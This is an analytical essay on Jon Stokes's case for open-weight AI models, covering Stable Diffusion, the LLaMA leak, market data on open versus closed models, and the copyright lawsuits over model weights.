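# Jon Stokes's case for open-source and open-weight AI models

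## Who is Jon Stokes, and why did Stable Diffusion matter to him?

Jon Stokes is an American technology writer and software engineer who co-founded the news site Ars Technica. He argues that people should be able to download AI models and run them on their own computers. If they cannot, he expects a few large companies to control what everyone else may do with the technology. He made this case most directly in two articles from early 2023, *Don't Let Disney Monopolize A.I.-Generated Art* in Reason and *Regulating AI won't protect Americans, it's about Big Tech having a monopoly* in Blaze Media. Both rely on the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022 for anyone to download.

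Stokes came to AI from computer hardware. His biography at Blaze Media lists a degree in computer engineering from Louisiana State University, two advanced degrees in the humanities from Harvard, and a long record of writing about microprocessors. New York Encounter's *Jon Stokes*, a short profile, adds a popular book on microprocessor architecture and a past job as a chief technology officer. His author's note at Reason describes him as web editor at the publication RETURN and author of a newsletter on AI and cryptocurrency. He has posted to the newsletter irregularly, and its front page in 2025 showed none of his posts between 30 June 2023 and 5 April 2025.

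Stokes has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder and chief product officer of Symbolic AI, which sells AI tools to publishers. In January 2026 the company announced, in *Symbolic.ai Partners with News Corp to Deploy AI Publishing Platform*, that News Corp would start using its product at Dow Jones Newswires. The product sends each task to the model that suits it best, and the company advertises independence from any single AI provider. Such a business benefits from a wide choice of models, which fits his argument. But it can also buy that choice from closed providers, and its customers are copyright owners, the kind of party whose claims against Stable Diffusion he had opposed three years earlier. The deal also came well after his articles. According to a report cited by Roush (2026) in *Dow Jones strikes deal with AI company*, Symbolic's other founder, Devin Wenig, first approached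 News Corp only about a year before the deal.

Stokes's older commitment to gun rights is probably a better guide to his outlook. He is one of the principals of Open Source Defense, a gun-rights group with an online newsletter. Gun Culture 2.0's *What I'm Reading* (2019) recommended the group for avoiding culture-war rhetoric and traced its name to the technology backgrounds of several founders. It also said Stokes was best known for a 2013 WIRED article that described the AR-15 rifle as a gadget. The group has since discussed home-made and 3D-printed firearms, for instance on The Firearm Blog's *TFB Behind The Gun Podcast #105*. Printable guns and downloadable models raise much the same question, because anyone with the file can print the gun or run the model. Stokes draws the parallel himself in both of his 2023 articles, which list 3D-printed gun files among the kinds of digital contraband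 that model files might join.

### Weights, and who holds them

A trained model is a file of numbers. Training starts with more or less random numbers. A program feeds the model an example, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and the final numbers are called the weights. Running the finished model to get an answer or a picture is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples to shift the weights towards, for example, one person's face or one style of drawing.

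The file is worth having because training the model costs far more than running it. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stability AI reported that training had occupied a cluster of 4,000 A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, for a month. Running the model needed one consumer graphics card with under 10 gigabytes of memory and took a few seconds per image. Once someone has paid for the training, anyone with the file and a decent gaming computer can use the model.

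The file is also small. 80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code* lists 860 million parameters for the main image network and 123 million for the part that processes the prompt. Each parameter is a single number, and at four bytes per number they take up just under 4 gigabytes. Stokes wrote at Blaze Media that the file is 2.5 to 4.5 gigabytes, depending on the version, and that the training images total 240 terabytes. That makes the file about 50,000 to 100,000 times smaller than the images used to train the model.

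The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Users send prompts to the developer's servers, through a website or an API (a channel by which other programs send requests), and receive only what the developer's rules allow. Anyone may download an open-weight model's weights and run them. Strictly speaking, open-source AI also requires the developer to supply the materials and the legal freedom to study, change and share the model.

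Stable Diffusion is not quite open source in the strict sense. Its makers published the code and weights and took the training images from LAION, an openly available collection, but they chose a licence from the OpenRAIL family. TechnoLlama's *The AI revolution is now open source* explains that such licences allow free use and redistribution but forbid a list of uses. Ordinary open-source licences have no such list. Stokes, like many others, still calls Stable Diffusion "fully open-source". His loose use of the term does little damage to his argument, which depends on whether a person can have and run the file and hardly at all on the licence terms.

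### The release of 22 August 2022

Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion, with help from the volunteer research groups EleutherAI and LAION and from Stability AI's staff. At first, only academic researchers could get the weights, on request, which the team told 80 Level was meant to prevent misuse. Meanwhile, more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day on Stability's service. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* then gave everyone a link to the weights, permission for commercial use, and a safety filter that was on by default but adjustable. The software developer Willison (2022) noted the release that day in *22nd August 2022* and called the model similar to DALL-E but "completely open source".

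The obvious comparison was DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had announced that April and which ran only on OpenAI's servers. Stability AI let people pay to use Stable Diffusion online with content filters, or download it for free and run it without them, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all-around improved version*. The weights were the same in both cases, but people who downloaded the model could run it on a computer they controlled.

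Users who controlled the computer running the model could also fix the seed, the number that determines an image's random starting point. In *Reason*, Stokes emphasizes that two people with the same model who use the same prompt, settings and seed will get the same picture, pixel for pixel. A line of text can therefore stand in for a large image file, but only if both people have the weights.

Users could also guide the model with images as well as text. Willison had tried to recreate his own photographs with DALL-E, but text alone never gave him the composition he wanted. With Stable Diffusion, he could supply a starting image and keep its layout while the model redrew the rest, and he thought this would let him get almost exactly what he had in mind. People also used this feature in ways no company had planned. Willison reported that one person made a rough 3D animation with a shell script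 and a two-word prompt.

Users could also change the model or move it to new hardware without asking permission. Stability AI recommended Nvidia chips and promised support for Apple laptops later, but within six days of the release, a programmer named Ben Firshman had published instructions for running the model on an M1 Mac. Others turned to Dreambooth, a method of fine-tuning an image model on a handful of pictures of one subject. Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* credits improvements to Dreambooth to two people with no connection to the original team, and by October 2022 it could also cite an open-source version of Stable Diffusion small enough for a phone. None of this was possible with DALL-E 2, because outsiders didn't have its weights.

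Not everyone could run Stable Diffusion on their own computer. The public release needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which ruled out most ordinary laptops, and Willison added that you could run it at home "if you can figure out how to set it up." Many people first used the open model through somebody else's website.

### "AI Content Generation"

Stokes began a tutorial series in his newsletter on 8 September 2022, seventeen days after the release. *AI Content Generation, Part 1* covers the basics of machine learning. Part 2 covers tasks and models, Part 3 covers Stable Diffusion in depth, and Part 4 covers what comes next. He wrote it for creators who wanted to use the tools and for journalists, academics and investors. He also invited anyone building in the field to contact him, since he might be able to connect them with funding. The investor Balaji Srinivasan recommended it on 12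 September, according to upcarta, a site that collects such recommendations.

Stokes's main advice in Part 1 is to treat a prompt as a search query rather than a command. On Stokes's account, the model turns the prompt into coordinates in a space of possible files, then returns the file nearest to them, often after several rounds of narrowing. Training corresponds to a search engine's crawling of the web, prompting to searching, and rewording a prompt to refining a search. People who have spent years learning to search Google well already have the skill they need.

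Researchers call this space latent space, and Stokes explains it with a simple example. He starts with a folder of vehicle pictures and scores each from 0 to 10 on how much it resembles an automobile, a bicycle, and a horse and buggy. A motorcycle might score 3, 4 and 0, which are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. Ten pictures make a cloud of points, and you can tell from its shape that most of the pictures are cars, even if you never open a file. A real model has far more than three dimensions and learns the qualities itself during training, but similar things still end up close together.

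Captions connect words to this space. Stable Diffusion's training images came with text, so the word "truck" ends up near the pictures of trucks. Stokes adds that without captions the model would still separate trucks from bicycles, but we would have no way to ask for one in English. Captions also explain why people were padding their prompts with phrases like "trending on artstation", which refers to a portfolio site for digital artists. The phrase moves the query towards the region shaped by images that came with those words.

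He then extends this to other uses of AI, counting generation (text in, image out), classification (image in, text out) and transformation (image in, image out) all as search. In an appendix, he extends the idea to metaphysics. Any digital file is a string of bits, and any string of bits is a whole number (0010 is 2), so every possible picture is already on the number line, and a generator finds it there. He recommends Borges's story "The Library of Babel" for more on this idea.

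This is very good advice on how to use the tools, but a looser account of how they work. A search engine returns a page that somebody wrote, whereas Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, and the result usually matches no training image. GPT-3, the OpenAI text model that Stokes also uses as an example, generates text one word fragment at a time rather than retrieving a finished document. Stokes guards against the worst misreading by writing that a model is "not a database" and holds no JPGs. But he also calls it "highly compressed", and Stability AI similarly described compressing humanity's visual information into a single file in its release notice. Within months, the artists suing the company were using the same word against it.

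Others were using the analogy at the time. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, liked to call such models "generative search engines", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever*.

### From enthusiasm to a case for open release

In Part 1, Stokes excitedly tells people who make text, images, video or code that deep learning is about to give them "superpowers", and that those willing to put in a little time can have them already. He opens with a fake modern-day *Seinfeld* scene that somebody had tweeted as dialogue. He thought anyone with a few basic skills would probably be able to turn such a joke into authentic-looking video within months. It took closer to three years. Convincing clips with synchronised speech arrived in 2025, first mainly from closed products such as Google's Veo 3.

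Nothing in Stokes's September 2022 tutorial depends on who holds the model weights. He discusses Stable Diffusion, GPT-3, DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen side by side, although the public could not use Imagen at the time. The superpowers he describes come from generative AI in general, so a closed service could provide them as well as a downloaded model could. He continued to write helpfully about closed tools, including in *ChatGPT Explained*, a guide for readers who, he felt, talked about OpenAI's chatbot as if it were a person and had no working understanding of its parts. Reading the tutorial as a manifesto for open models means projecting his later views onto it.

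Stokes was explicitly arguing for open release by early 2023. His Reason article responds to a lawsuit that artists filed against Stability AI that January, and his Blaze Media article mentions Bard, the chatbot that Google announced in February. The argument is somewhat older, since he says in the Blaze article that he has already written "at length" in his newsletter about the forces opposing what he calls decentralized AI, meaning many people and organisations running their own models.

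By the time Stokes writes in Reason, his whole argument depends on the distinction between open and closed models. He promises readers "a movie studio's worth of creative and technical talent" on their laptops. This is his superpowers idea again, but running the model on a laptop is now essential to it. If the courts made it impossible to host the weights publicly, he argues, generative AI would survive only behind the APIs of companies that can filter what their customers make. Disney could strike a deal with those companies and replace most of its artists, while independent artists without access to the same tools would have to compete by hand.

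That last step is easy to dispute, because independent artists can buy a subscription to a closed service, and many do. Losing the download would not force them all to work by hand. They would lose the ability to make things the provider forbids, to fine-tune the model as they please, and to keep working if the provider changes its terms. Stable Diffusion's first users had been exploring much the same freedoms. Losing them matters, but it supports a narrower case than the one Stokes states.

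In the Blaze Media article, Stokes extends the example of Stable Diffusion from art to search. If a few gigabytes can hold so much information about pictures, he reasons, then a file of around 3 gigabytes, the size of a large mobile game, might answer three-quarters of the everyday questions people now send to a search engine.

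## Why does he think open models threaten the largest AI companies?

Stokes argues that if a 3-gigabyte file could answer most everyday questions, people would have much less reason to take those questions to Microsoft or Google. He concludes that the big companies can't profit from AI chat unless they first get rid of the models people can run themselves.

Stokes starts from Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, published the day after Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Scott was Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Altman ran OpenAI, which supplied the model. Stokes quotes Scott as saying that gaining search share would be great for Microsoft even if adverts in chat earned less than ordinary search adverts. In the same passage, Altman can't conceive of failing to "ring the cash register". Stokes agrees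 that they will probably find a way to make money. He points out that Google also ran a search engine before it had a business model, which it eventually bought.

The Blaze Media article has no date. *ChatGPT creator aims jab at 'lethargic' Google* (Taylor, 2023) dates the interview to 8 February 2023, so Stokes can't have written the article before then. He treats the new Bing as news, which suggests he wrote it within a few weeks of the interview. It may have run first in Return, where he was web editor, because Blaze Media bought that publication. The date determines when his five-year forecast comes due, which is about February 2028.

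### The argument step by step

Stokes argues that every plan for making money from chat needs users to come to the company's own servers. If advertisers pay, a company such as Microsoft takes a cut as the intermediary between them and the users. If users pay, by subscription or per question, they are paying the company to run the model for them. Someone who runs a model at home doesn't see the adverts or pay the fees.

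He then imagines software that would draw users away. One app might answer questions from Wikipedia and Reddit, fetching fresh pages as needed. Another might rely on news sites and forums that supply data for a share of the revenue. The New York Times could sell an app that answers from its archive, and a recipe site could offer its own chatbot. None of this needs Microsoft or Google, so he argues that decentralized AI "can and will cut them out entirely" unless someone stops it. Before any business model can work for these companies, he writes, "they will first have to kill decentralized AI", and he expects them to do so by getting model files treated as contraband.

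Stokes answers two objections. Running a model takes a lot of computing power, but he expects research to bring the cost down, and he thinks phones will answer many queries quickly after a few product cycles. Models also make up facts, which he calls a big problem, but he expects them to improve because everyone in the field is working on it.

The point about servers is sound. The imagined apps are less convincing, because Stokes doesn't separate a model on the reader's own device from a chatbot on a publisher's website. A newspaper can build its chatbot on a closed model rented from OpenAI, which then earns money from the newspaper instead of the reader. Publishers can also license their articles to AI companies, as News Corp did with OpenAI in 2024. A publisher's chatbot bypasses the big companies only if the publisher has a good enough open model and somewhere to run it.

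The 3-gigabyte estimate is even shakier. Stokes takes it from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. A picture of a tree can be good even if every leaf is misplaced, but a wrong date makes an answer wrong. A smaller model has less room for facts, so shrinking it to cut the computing cost tends to worsen the problem of invented facts. Letting the model look things up, as Stokes's imagined apps do, helps a great deal. But searching the whole web requires a search engine, and Google and Microsoft run two of the largest.

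Stokes's biggest leap is from saying that open models threaten the largest AI companies to saying that these companies must kill open models. A company with a cheap rival can also improve its product, lower its prices, or give away a version of its own. Stokes doesn't discuss these options, and the large companies have since tried all three.

### The LLaMA leak

The first large test of Stokes's argument with language models came within weeks. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Willison (2023), in *Introducing LLaMA*, quoted the claim in Meta's paper that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at a tenth of the size. Meta also wrote in the paper that it hoped LLaMA would "help democratize the access and study" of such models, since it could run on a single graphics chip, but it gave the weights only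 to researchers whose applications it approved. Stokes's article doesn't mention LLaMA, so it doesn't show what he thought of the later leak.

About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a download that users pass directly to one another. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) cited Vice's observation that this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Meta said it would continue its open research practices.

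The developer shawwn (2023) gave The Verge a first-hand account of downloading Meta's leaked model. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. He could use it to download the weights from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. He told everyone about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Ninety minutes later he had copied everything to Cloudflare, whose storage service charges nothing for outgoing data. Cloudflare is one of the four platforms that Stokes expected to join an effective ban.

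Meta (2023) then sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright notice on 20 March, naming shawwn's repository llama-dl, which held a script for downloading the model. GitHub applied the notice to the repository and all its copies, 403 in total. Stokes had expected a large company to behave roughly this way, but the weights had already been circulating for more than two weeks.

People had also made them much easier to use. On Friday 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov created llama.cpp, a tool for running LLaMA on a Mac laptop, and versions for Windows soon followed, according to Slashdot's *You Can Now Run a GPT-3 Level AI Model On Your Laptop*. The tool can round each of the model's numbers to 4 bits, which loses some precision but makes the file far smaller. In *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp*, Willison (2023) reduced the 7-billion-parameter model to a 4-gigabyte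 file, close to Stokes's guess of about 3 gigabytes for his question-answering app.

Phones ran the model sooner than Stokes expected. He thought they would need a few product cycles of better hardware, but most of the early gain in speed came from software that volunteers wrote in a few days. Willison (2023) recorded the progress day by day in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. On 11 March somebody ran the model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, at ten seconds per token (a token is a word or part of a word). On 13 March it ran on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and by the next day an older Pixel 5 needed only one second.

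The raw model could only continue text. On 6 March, shawwn thought a research group might turn it into a personal ChatGPT within a year or so. A Stanford team had got partway there by 13 March with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. The team held back Alpaca's weights, but a hobbyist's installer called Dalai soon let people run an Alpaca model at home. Pirate Wires (2023) repeated the claim that Alpaca behaved much like text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's paid models.

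Meta changed course within four months of its copyright notice, releasing Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 under what Willison called an open licence, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta's permission. Members of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) had already written to Mark Zuckerberg with concerns about misuse of the leaked model. By the day after the release, Ollama, a program for running models on a laptop, could download Llama 2 without requiring users to register or join a waiting list.

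The leak supports Stokes's view of the technology. Small models became usable at home faster than he had predicted, and a large company did try to get the files taken down. But his economic argument doesn't explain why a company like Meta would release the next version on purpose.

### How good are the models people can download?

By 2026, the best open-weight models were close behind the best closed ones on many tests. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open-source AI, put the average gap at 3% in its first *State of Open Source AI* report. Open Source For You's *Mozilla Challenges Monopolies With Inaugural State of Open Source AI Report* (2026) dates the report to 14 July and cites outside analysts who warn that the average hides uneven results.

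According to Carey (2026) in *Mozilla Report*, open models match closed ones on coding, following instructions and general knowledge, but closed models still lead on reasoning and on complex tasks that the model must work through in many steps by itself. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the hardest test of such work in Mozilla's report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model scored 67.9%. NeuronFeed reports a smaller gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 57, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 61. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger closed models since then.

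Stokes's everyday questions depend mostly on general knowledge, where the open models do well. But the best open models don't fit on a laptop. According to Krikorian's *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Moonshot's latest Kimi model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, more than 450 times the size of the app Stokes imagines. Hardly anyone can run such a model at home, so nearly everyone who uses it sends queries to somebody's servers. Unlike with a closed model, any company can download the weights and run those servers, but users still can't run the model as an app on their phones.

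The models that fit on a personal computer have also improved. In November 2026, Willison reported that Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, could interpret model weights on his laptop. At 4 bits per parameter, that model takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, while a 3-gigabyte file holds only about 6 billion parameters. Models of roughly that size are cheap, but few people use them because of their limited performance, according to BestHub's *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*. That finding comes from a service that runs models online, so it excludes people who run small models on their own phones. Stokes never defined an everyday question or explained where he got 75%, so his estimate is hard to check.

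### A third of the work and 4% of the money

Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the money. But according to Business Standard (2026), the one-third figure is their share of tokens on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many different models. That figure excludes conversations in ChatGPT's own app, and developers who sign up for a service with many models are presumably more willing than most to try an open one.

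Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 1–2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025, according to a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z cited in a Mozilla commentary in Fortune (2026). By June 2026, according to Business Standard, the five models with the most tokens on OpenRouter were all open-weight, although open models didn't lead in the number of requests. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also draws on the Mozilla report but puts open models' share of tokens at 20%, without explaining the difference. It repeats the 4% figure for revenue.

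If those shares describe the same market, closed models earn about twelve times as much per token as open ones, or about six times if the open share is 20%. This is partly because any company can download an open model and sell access to it, so competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. Business Standard reports that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in the three years to 2026. Mozilla gives open models much of the credit, since Meta's Llama 3.1 and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek forced other companies to cut their prices in 2024.

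This is the best evidence for Stokes's view that open models threaten the big companies, although the threat comes through prices, which he doesn't discuss. When customers are able to leave a closed service, the company has to charge less, so even customers who stay benefit.

But the 4% is also strong evidence against his conclusion. Closed companies take nearly all the revenue in a market full of free alternatives, so they didn't have to eliminate decentralized AI before they could charge for their own models. Competition from open models presumably does reduce their profits, which revenue share doesn't measure. Still, many customers pay more for a better model. BestHub reports that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use, though that figure seems to come from comparing different models, so it only roughly indicates how a price cut would affect use.

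Businesses also find open models harder to deploy. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, but only 51% had deployed one in a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models. SlashData, which ran the survey, blames a lack of tools and support more than the quality of the models. Krikorian thinks power is moving to what he calls the agentic harness, the software around a model that determines what it can see, remember and do. Customers could use an open model and still find it hard to leave the company that supplies the harness. Stokes doesn't account for this, because he assumes that whoever runs the model controls the service.

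### Why would a big company give its models away?

Meta makes its money from adverts on its social networks and had no chatbot business to protect in 2023, so a good free model could hurt its rivals' sales without hurting its own. Other large companies also have reasons to support open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Hugging Face (2026), which hosts downloadable models, names Nvidia as the strongest contributor among the big technology companies. Microsoft's plans for Bing had convinced Stokes that the incumbents had to strangle open models in the "cradle", but Microsoft also rents out computers on which customers run them. In July 2026, it and 34 other companies signed an open letter warning the US government against restricting open models too much.

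Google and OpenAI are harder for Stokes to explain, because they sell what he thought open models would destroy. Google has released its Gemma models since 2024, including some small enough to run on a phone, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Stokes could reply that both companies keep their best models closed and release only those that won't do their business much harm. That seems to me to describe their interests correctly, but it weakens his case, because a company that can tolerate open models slightly weaker than its own doesn't need to eliminate them.

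Open models also depend on rich sponsors. Before LLaMA, the largest public language model had 20 billion parameters, according to shawwn, who helped start the volunteer group EleutherAI. He recalled that volunteers with almost unlimited free time needed several months just to organise the training data. The leading open models of 2026 come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and France's Mistral. Open models receive 4% of the revenue, so much of the money for training has to come from sponsors with other reasons to pay, and they can change their minds. People can keep the models they have already downloaded, but those will slowly fall out of date. This dependence matters less to Stokes's argument than it first appears, because he was asking who answers the queries, and several sponsors in different countries are safer than one.

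### The five-year forecast

Stokes ends by predicting, though he hopes he is wrong, that in five years people will still run all their queries on Big Tech's servers. With a little over a year to go, he is mostly right, especially about ordinary users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet reported more than a billion monthly users of Google's Gemini app in October. "All" is too strong, because many enthusiasts and some businesses run their own models, and OpenAI counts as Big Tech only if the term includes Microsoft's partner.

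Stokes seems to have been wrong about why people would stay with central services. He expected the big platforms to treat unauthorised model files as contraband. Yet Krikorian counts two million open models on Hugging Face, many of which run on a laptop, and over a billion people use the central services anyway.

Convenience explains this better. Pirate Wires published a beginner's guide to running Alpaca in March 2023, warning that most people would get lost in the existing instructions. Installers have since removed much of that difficulty, but a local model still takes up memory and drains the battery, and the models that fit on a phone are weaker than the ones in a data centre. ChatGPT opens in a browser and has a free version. Stokes expected the falling cost of inference to help people run their own models, but it also made it cheaper for the big companies to answer questions for free.

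Stokes claimed that decentralized AI would cut out Microsoft and Google if people were allowed to use it. People have been free to download capable language models since 2023, but most have never tried, which is a problem for his argument. He may still be proved right, since the models that fit on a laptop keep improving and he did allow several years for phones to catch up. For that to happen, though, local models will have to become easier or better to use than a free website, not just legal to download.

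## How does he think open models could be suppressed, and has it happened?

Stokes expected people to stay on Big Tech's servers because they would lose access to model files. He wrote at Blaze Media that this could happen without legislation if a handful of large companies agreed that the files, and the apps and sites built on them, pose a threat. He named four platforms that "can and probably will" do so: Google Play, Apple's app stores, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cloudflare.

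Apple, Google, AWS and Cloudflare each control a step between a model and its user. Apple's and Google's app stores decide what most people can install on a phone. AWS rents out the servers on which websites and apps run, and Cloudflare delivers files and shields sites from attack. A developer whom all four turn away can still put a file online, but far fewer people will find it or be able to use it. A loose precedent is the social network Parler, which Google, Apple and Amazon dropped within about three days in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. It was offline for a month.

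Stokes's list leaves out GitHub and Hugging Face, where people get models. Meta sent its takedown notice over LLaMA to GitHub. The list also leaves out card payment processors, which can cut off a site's income without removing any files.

He expected the platforms to justify a ban with one of four arguments: that model files violate copyright because developers trained them on copyrighted data, that users can coax hate speech out of text models, that text models will make disinformation much worse, or that image models will produce fake pornography of real people, many of them children. He says Google employees, independent artists, "profiteering lawyers" and others were already working on these arguments. He doesn't weigh any of the four in the article, although the last concerns a serious harm.

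Stokes compares the future status of model files to that of child pornography, pirated films, malware and 3D-printed gun files, but these cases are very different. Possessing images of child abuse is a crime in most countries, and platforms search for known images by fingerprint, a short code computed from the picture. Companies block malware mainly because their customers want them to. The gun files are the closest match, and their history should encourage him. In May 2013, the US State Department told Defense Distributed to take down its plans for a printable pistol because posting them might break export rules. People had already downloaded the plans about 100,000 times, and copies have circulated ever since.

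### A film in a few lines of text

In Reason, Stokes explains why Disney in particular should want the model files gone. Two people who use the same model, prompt, settings and seed get the same picture, and he extends this to video. A text model writes a script from a prompt and a seed, and another model turns the script into a finished cartoon. Stokes can then "publish" a feature-length Mickey Mouse film to everyone who has the same open models by posting a few hundred characters of text, a whole number and a list of settings.

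He thinks it would be absurd for Disney to sue over so little text, and he doubts the courts would side with the company. He thinks the viewer is safe too. He compares making a film of Mickey on your own laptop to drawing Mickey in Photoshop and hanging the picture in your bedroom, since in both cases you haven't sold the work or shown it to anyone.

Both points are weaker than he makes them sound. US copyright law reserves the making of derivative works to the owner, as well as the selling of them. A private drawing is normally safe because a court would probably excuse it as fair use and because nobody finds out. Nor does a short text protect the person who posts it. The link that starts a torrent download is also very short, and rights owners have spent years suing sites that post such links. Someone who posts the recipe for a Mickey film is encouraging others to make one, and US courts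 can hold people liable for encouraging infringement. (The copyright on the earliest Mickey, from 1928, expired in the United States at the start of 2024, but later versions are still protected.)

The example also helps the other side. A few hundred characters can't describe how Mickey looks, moves and sounds, and the seed supplies only random variation. The model files must therefore hold whatever makes the film recognisable, which is close to what the artists allege. The shorter the text, the more of Mickey those files must hold.

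### Do the weights contain copies?

The artists who sued Stability AI define "derivative work" to include the software as well as the pictures it makes. They say the software contains "compressed copies" of the works used to train it. Stokes calls this the deadliest claim in the complaint. If only the pictures infringe, the copyright owner can pursue the people who make and sell them. If the weights infringe, the owner can send a takedown notice to every site that hosts the file. US law protects a host from liability for its users' uploads only if it removes infringing material when notified, so most hosts comply without waiting for a judge. A copyright claim could therefore remove model files from most hosting sites under existing law.

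At Blaze Media, Stokes calls the small size of Stable Diffusion's file relative to its training images "an astonishing level of compression", which doesn't help his case. Ordinary compression gives back the original picture, or one that looks the same, and it can shrink a photograph perhaps ten times before the damage shows. Stable Diffusion was trained on billions of images. Even if there were only two billion, the largest version of the file would have about two bytes for each, enough to store two letters of text. Nobody could recover all the pictures from that, so the artists' phrase is wrong as a description of the whole training set. Stokes would have done better to say that the model learns patterns that many images share.

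The average doesn't rule out stored copies, though, because a 4.5-gigabyte file has room for tens of thousands of ordinary photographs, and a model can memorise an image that recurs often in its training data much more faithfully than one that appears once. Georgetown Law's *Disney, NBC Universal, and DreamWorks File Major IP Lawsuit* (2025) notes that Stable Diffusion has occasionally reproduced the watermark of Getty Images, a stock-photo company. In its US lawsuit against Stability AI, Getty therefore claims trademark as well as copyright infringement, and it asks for more than $1 billion. The reproduced watermark shows that a model can retain a detail repeated across many pictures, although it isn't a copy of anyone's photograph.

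The film studios' complaint against Midjourney, another image generator, has more striking examples. Even generic prompts such as "animated toys" and "popular movie screencap" produced recognisable characters, and some outputs closely matched particular film frames. Georgetown Law suggests that some of those frames may have reached the model through news articles, thousands of which reprinted the same promotional stills. That repetition would also explain why the model learned them so well.

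So the artists are probably right about some famous, much-repeated images and wrong about most of the rest. That is limited comfort to Stokes, because nobody can cleanly delete Yoda from a file of weights the way a host can delete one pirated film from a folder. A successful claim over a few memorised images could therefore suppress the whole model.

### What the artists are owed

Stokes mostly answers the artists by warning that if they won, they would lose the open models and Disney would still have the closed ones. He doesn't say whether Stability AI should have asked the artists for permission or paid them.

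The artists have a strong grievance, because developers used their pictures without permission to build a product that can compete with them for work. Stokes himself says that such models can produce endless new pictures in a particular artist's style. Copyright doesn't protect a style as such, which helps explain why the artists' lawyers targeted the training and the model file. An illustrator who has lost commissions to a model trained on her own portfolio has a claim to consent and payment, even if Disney might also gain from that claim.

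A developer could respect consent and still publish open weights by training only on pictures that it had licensed or whose copyright had expired. But licensing billions of pictures is expensive, which favours companies with a lot of money or a huge archive of their own, such as Disney, over groups with neither, such as the volunteers who assembled Stable Diffusion's training data. Stokes therefore has a good point that a rule meant to protect small artists could leave only large companies able to train models. Paying rights owners from a common fund might avoid this. Several European countries already charge a levy on copying devices and share the proceeds among rights owners. Stokes doesn't discuss any arrangement of this kind.

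### What Disney did

In early 2023, Stokes wrote that Disney and the rest of Hollywood were "eerily quiet" about Stable Diffusion. On 11 June 2025, Disney, Universal and DreamWorks sued Midjourney. According to Georgetown Law, this was the first lawsuit by major Hollywood studios against an AI company. Stokes was right that Disney would treat image generators as a threat to its business.

But Midjourney is a closed service that doesn't give users its weights. Georgetown Law says the studios chose it because Stability AI and OpenAI were already fighting other lawsuits, while Midjourney had revenue of around $200 million and no major suit against it. The studios asked the court to stop Midjourney from offering its service without protections against copying their characters. A closed company can meet such a demand by filtering prompts and pictures. The publisher of an open-weight model can't,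 because users can switch the filter off. If courts began to expect filters from every developer, that would harm open models more than Midjourney.

Disney's agreement with OpenAI, announced in December 2025, is closer to what Stokes predicted almost three years earlier, when he described a partnership between Disney and a closed provider. Techdirt's *How Generative AI Is Enabling More Connections With True Fans* quotes the terms. A three-year licence would let Sora, OpenAI's video generator, use more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. Disney would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and both companies promised "robust controls" on what people could make.

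The announcement was about letting fans make short videos with Disney's characters, whereas he had imagined Disney using closed models to replace its artists. That is a small version of the Mickey business he wanted everybody to have, except that Disney and OpenAI would choose the characters and set the limits. It also supports part of the artists' complaint, because Disney was big enough to negotiate terms for the use of its characters and a freelance illustrator isn't.

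### Washington and the Chinese models

The strongest push to restrict open models came from the US government in 2026, and it had little to do with the four justifications on Stokes's list. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) traces the renewed concern in Washington to the rapid rise of Moonshot's Kimi model. Officials looked for ways short of a ban to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, such as limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence.

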